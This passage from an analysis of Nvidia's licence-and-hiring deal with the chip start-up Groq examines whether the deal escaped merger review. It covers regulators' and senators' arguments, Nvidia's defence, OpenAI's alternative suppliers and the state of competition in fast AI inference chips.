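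Foreign authorities have been more willing to call such deals mergers. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection, because the team and its know-how amounted to a business. It then cleared the deal, since Inflection had been a weak competitor. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but dropped the case when EU countries withdrew their requests for a review. Germany's Federal Cartel Office agreed that it was a merger, but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for the office to act.

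The Next Web suggests that EU rules may not cover a licence followed by hiring, but in the Inflection case European officials were willing to treat the two steps as one merger. They lacked clear authority over it because the start-up was too small. Groq could also be too small, and no foreign authority appears to have opened a case on its deal with Nvidia.

### Whether the US rules will change

Ferguson said in a January 2026 interview that the FTC was beginning to examine acqui-hires, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). On 25 March the FTC and the Justice Department asked for public comments on their filing rules. They were concerned about unreported deals that have the "practical effect of eliminating a market participant", including licences combined with hiring, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FTC and DOJ Launch Joint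 Public Inquiry Into HSR Act Premerger Notification* (2026). Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* that on 26 March the FTC's top antitrust official said reverse acqui-hires seem designed solely to avoid reporting.

These statements show that the agencies are suspicious, but they also help Nvidia a little, because officials who were sure that the existing rules covered such deals would have less need to ask the public whether to change them. A wider rule would cause problems too, since companies license software and hire each other's engineers all the time. Davis Polk's *Antitrust agencies request public comment* (2026) warns against a flood of filings for ordinary business.

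In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC was "actively studying" whether its tools were sufficient. He said the agency had become better at finding these deals before they closed, but that the companies usually believe they don't have to file. He urged them to stop looking for clever structures, because the FTC would not hold up a legal deal. The comment period ended on 26 May, and neither agency appears to have proposed a new rule on acqui-hires since then.

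### The senators' argument

In a letter to Jensen Huang dated 19 March 2026, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argue that Nvidia has acquired Groq "in all but name" (Warren and Blumenthal 2026). They say Nvidia controls roughly 90% of the market for high-end data-centre GPUs, but that inference is more competitive than training and Groq was an emerging threat in inference. They argue that Nvidia extended its dominance to the part of the market where it was most vulnerable by taking Groq's key engineers.

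They also argue that the licence's non-exclusivity has little practical effect. Another company could license the same design, but the technology is falling behind because the people who would have improved it now work for Nvidia.

This is the most convincing part of the letter, because Nvidia attributes most of the price to the team and its future work in its accounts, and Groq has not announced another licensee.

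Other parts of the letter are weaker. The senators repeat a CNBC report that Nvidia would get "all of Groq's assets", but according to Nvidia's annual report, the deal excluded Groq's products and customer contracts. Their evidence that Groq's chips were cheaper to run comes from a Groq investor and from Groq's claim of up to tenfold energy savings, which published measurements don't support. They also misquote the avoidance regulation, replacing "the act" with "antitrust law". The original wording is narrower, because the regulation determines whether companies have to file, not whether a deal is legal.

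The senators asked Nvidia to explain by 3 April why it had not bought Groq outright, who would own the LPU's intellectual property, and whether other companies could still license it. They also questioned the future of Groq's partnership with the US Department of Energy, which Groq had announced six days before the Nvidia deal.

### Nvidia's reply and the case for the deal

Nvidia responded that it had not acquired Groq, according to Catenaa's *Nvidia $20Bn Deal With Groq To Be Probed By Senate* (2026). Nvidia does not appear to have published answers to the senators' individual questions. When the Justice Department's investigation became public, a spokesperson called Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed". The Next Web pointed out that this defends the deal's result without explaining its structure.

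A better defence than the one Nvidia gave is that it put Groq's design into production and can sell the LPX to far more customers than Groq could have reached alone. In what economists call a killer acquisition, a company buys a competitor to suppress it and shuts the product down. Ferguson made a similar point about AI in general in the MLex interview, saying that companies are more likely to buy technology to improve their own products than to eliminate a rival.

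Kazimirov sees possible benefits too. Groq's engineers could help Nvidia speed up inference and reduce the effects of the memory shortage, since LPUs use SRAM instead of scarce HBM. But he thinks Nvidia should have to explain why a simple non-exclusive licence wasn't enough. Without the hiring, Nvidia could have used the design while Groq's team kept improving it and competing with Nvidia. A licence alone probably wasn't enough because Nvidia, like any other licensee, needed the people who understood the compiler.

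It isn't certain how strong a competitor Groq would have become. Kazimirov considers Groq much stronger than the start-ups in the 2024 deals, partly because it expected $500 million in revenue, but its actual revenue was only about a fifth of that. Groq had recently raised money, so it wasn't about to fail, but it would still have needed a lot more to develop new chips and build them in large numbers.

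### What the August investment changes

The August round doesn't affect whether Nvidia should have reported the December deal, but each side can cite it as evidence. Groq's survival supports Nvidia's claim that it did not absorb the company.

Critics see the round as confirmation that Groq has changed from Nvidia's competitor into its customer. Groq may still have the right to license its design to one of Nvidia's rivals, but it now has good reasons not to, because it needs Nvidia's machines during a shortage and wants Nvidia's money. In their February letter, Warren and colleagues cited official merger guidelines, which warn that even a partial acquisition can weaken a company's incentive to compete. Most of that damage was done eight months before the round, when Groq lost its chip designers. Nvidia's investment would mainly make Groq less likely to return to chip design.

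Nvidia may not have to report the investment either. Groq LLC announced the round, and a limited liability company isn't a corporation under the HSR rules. Buying a stake in an LLC is reportable only if it gives the buyer control, which usually means a right to at least half of the profits. The entire August round was for only a tenth of Groq. If the investors are buying voting shares in a corporation instead, Nvidia might have to file for a stake worth more than $133.9 million.

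### Did OpenAI lose a supplier?

The most concrete harm the senators' letter alleges is that the deal "shut down" talks between OpenAI and Groq. OpenAI had reportedly considered Groq's chips as a more efficient alternative to Nvidia's for some inference work. The claim comes from a Reuters exclusive of 3 February 2026, which relied on unnamed sources.

The report is plausible, since Groq was losing most of its staff and could hardly promise OpenAI a new generation of chips. But the talks might have failed anyway, and the size of the possible order is unknown. The senators note that OpenAI later agreed to use 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia. That is about 55 times Groq's total capacity in August, so Groq could have supplied only a small part of it for years.

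OpenAI also found another supplier of fast chips, Cerebras. In January 2026, three weeks after the Groq deal, the two companies announced an agreement for 750 megawatts of computing through 2028, reportedly worth more than $10 billion. OpenAI lost an option, and perhaps some bargaining power with Cerebras and Nvidia, but it did not have to rely on Nvidia alone.

### Who else sells fast inference?

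Three of Nvidia's competitors have orders far larger than anything Groq had announced. The companies disclosed these orders between October 2025 and January 2026, so the totals may have changed since.

| Supplier | Customer and size of agreement | Compared with Groq's 54 megawatts | Main fast memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | OpenAI, 750 megawatts | 14 times | SRAM |
| Google (TPUs) | Anthropic, up to one million chips and more than 1 gigawatt | more than 18 times | HBM |
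| AMD | OpenAI, 6 gigawatts | 111 times | HBM |

Cerebras is the closest substitute for Groq. It raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $23 billion in February 2026. In the tests on Gemma 4 31B, only Nvidia's LPX was faster than Cerebras.

Google's TPUs and AMD's GPUs are less direct substitutes. Like Nvidia's GPUs, they rely on HBM, so they compete mainly for the much larger business of serving many people at moderate speed.

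Whether competition suffered depends on how widely a court would define the market. Groq was a tiny part of the market for all AI chips, with revenue around 0.05% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for fiscal 2026. In a narrower market for very fast inference, it was one of only three well-known independent suppliers, along with Cerebras and SambaNova.

Even in that narrow market, the number of suppliers may not have fallen, because Nvidia took Groq's place. But Nvidia had the money and engineers to develop its own fast inference chip, so without the deal customers might have had both Nvidia and Groq to choose from. Courts find such cases difficult because they have to predict how the two companies would have developed without the deal. Prices are not yet evidence either way, because Nvidia has not published one for the LPX.

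The deal's $17 billion payment also gives investors a strong reason to fund other chip start-ups, some of which might grow into serious rivals to Nvidia. But if their most profitable exit is a similar deal with Nvidia, it could end up with their designs too. The Next Web reports that Nvidia is already in talks with Rebellions, a Korean maker of inference chips.
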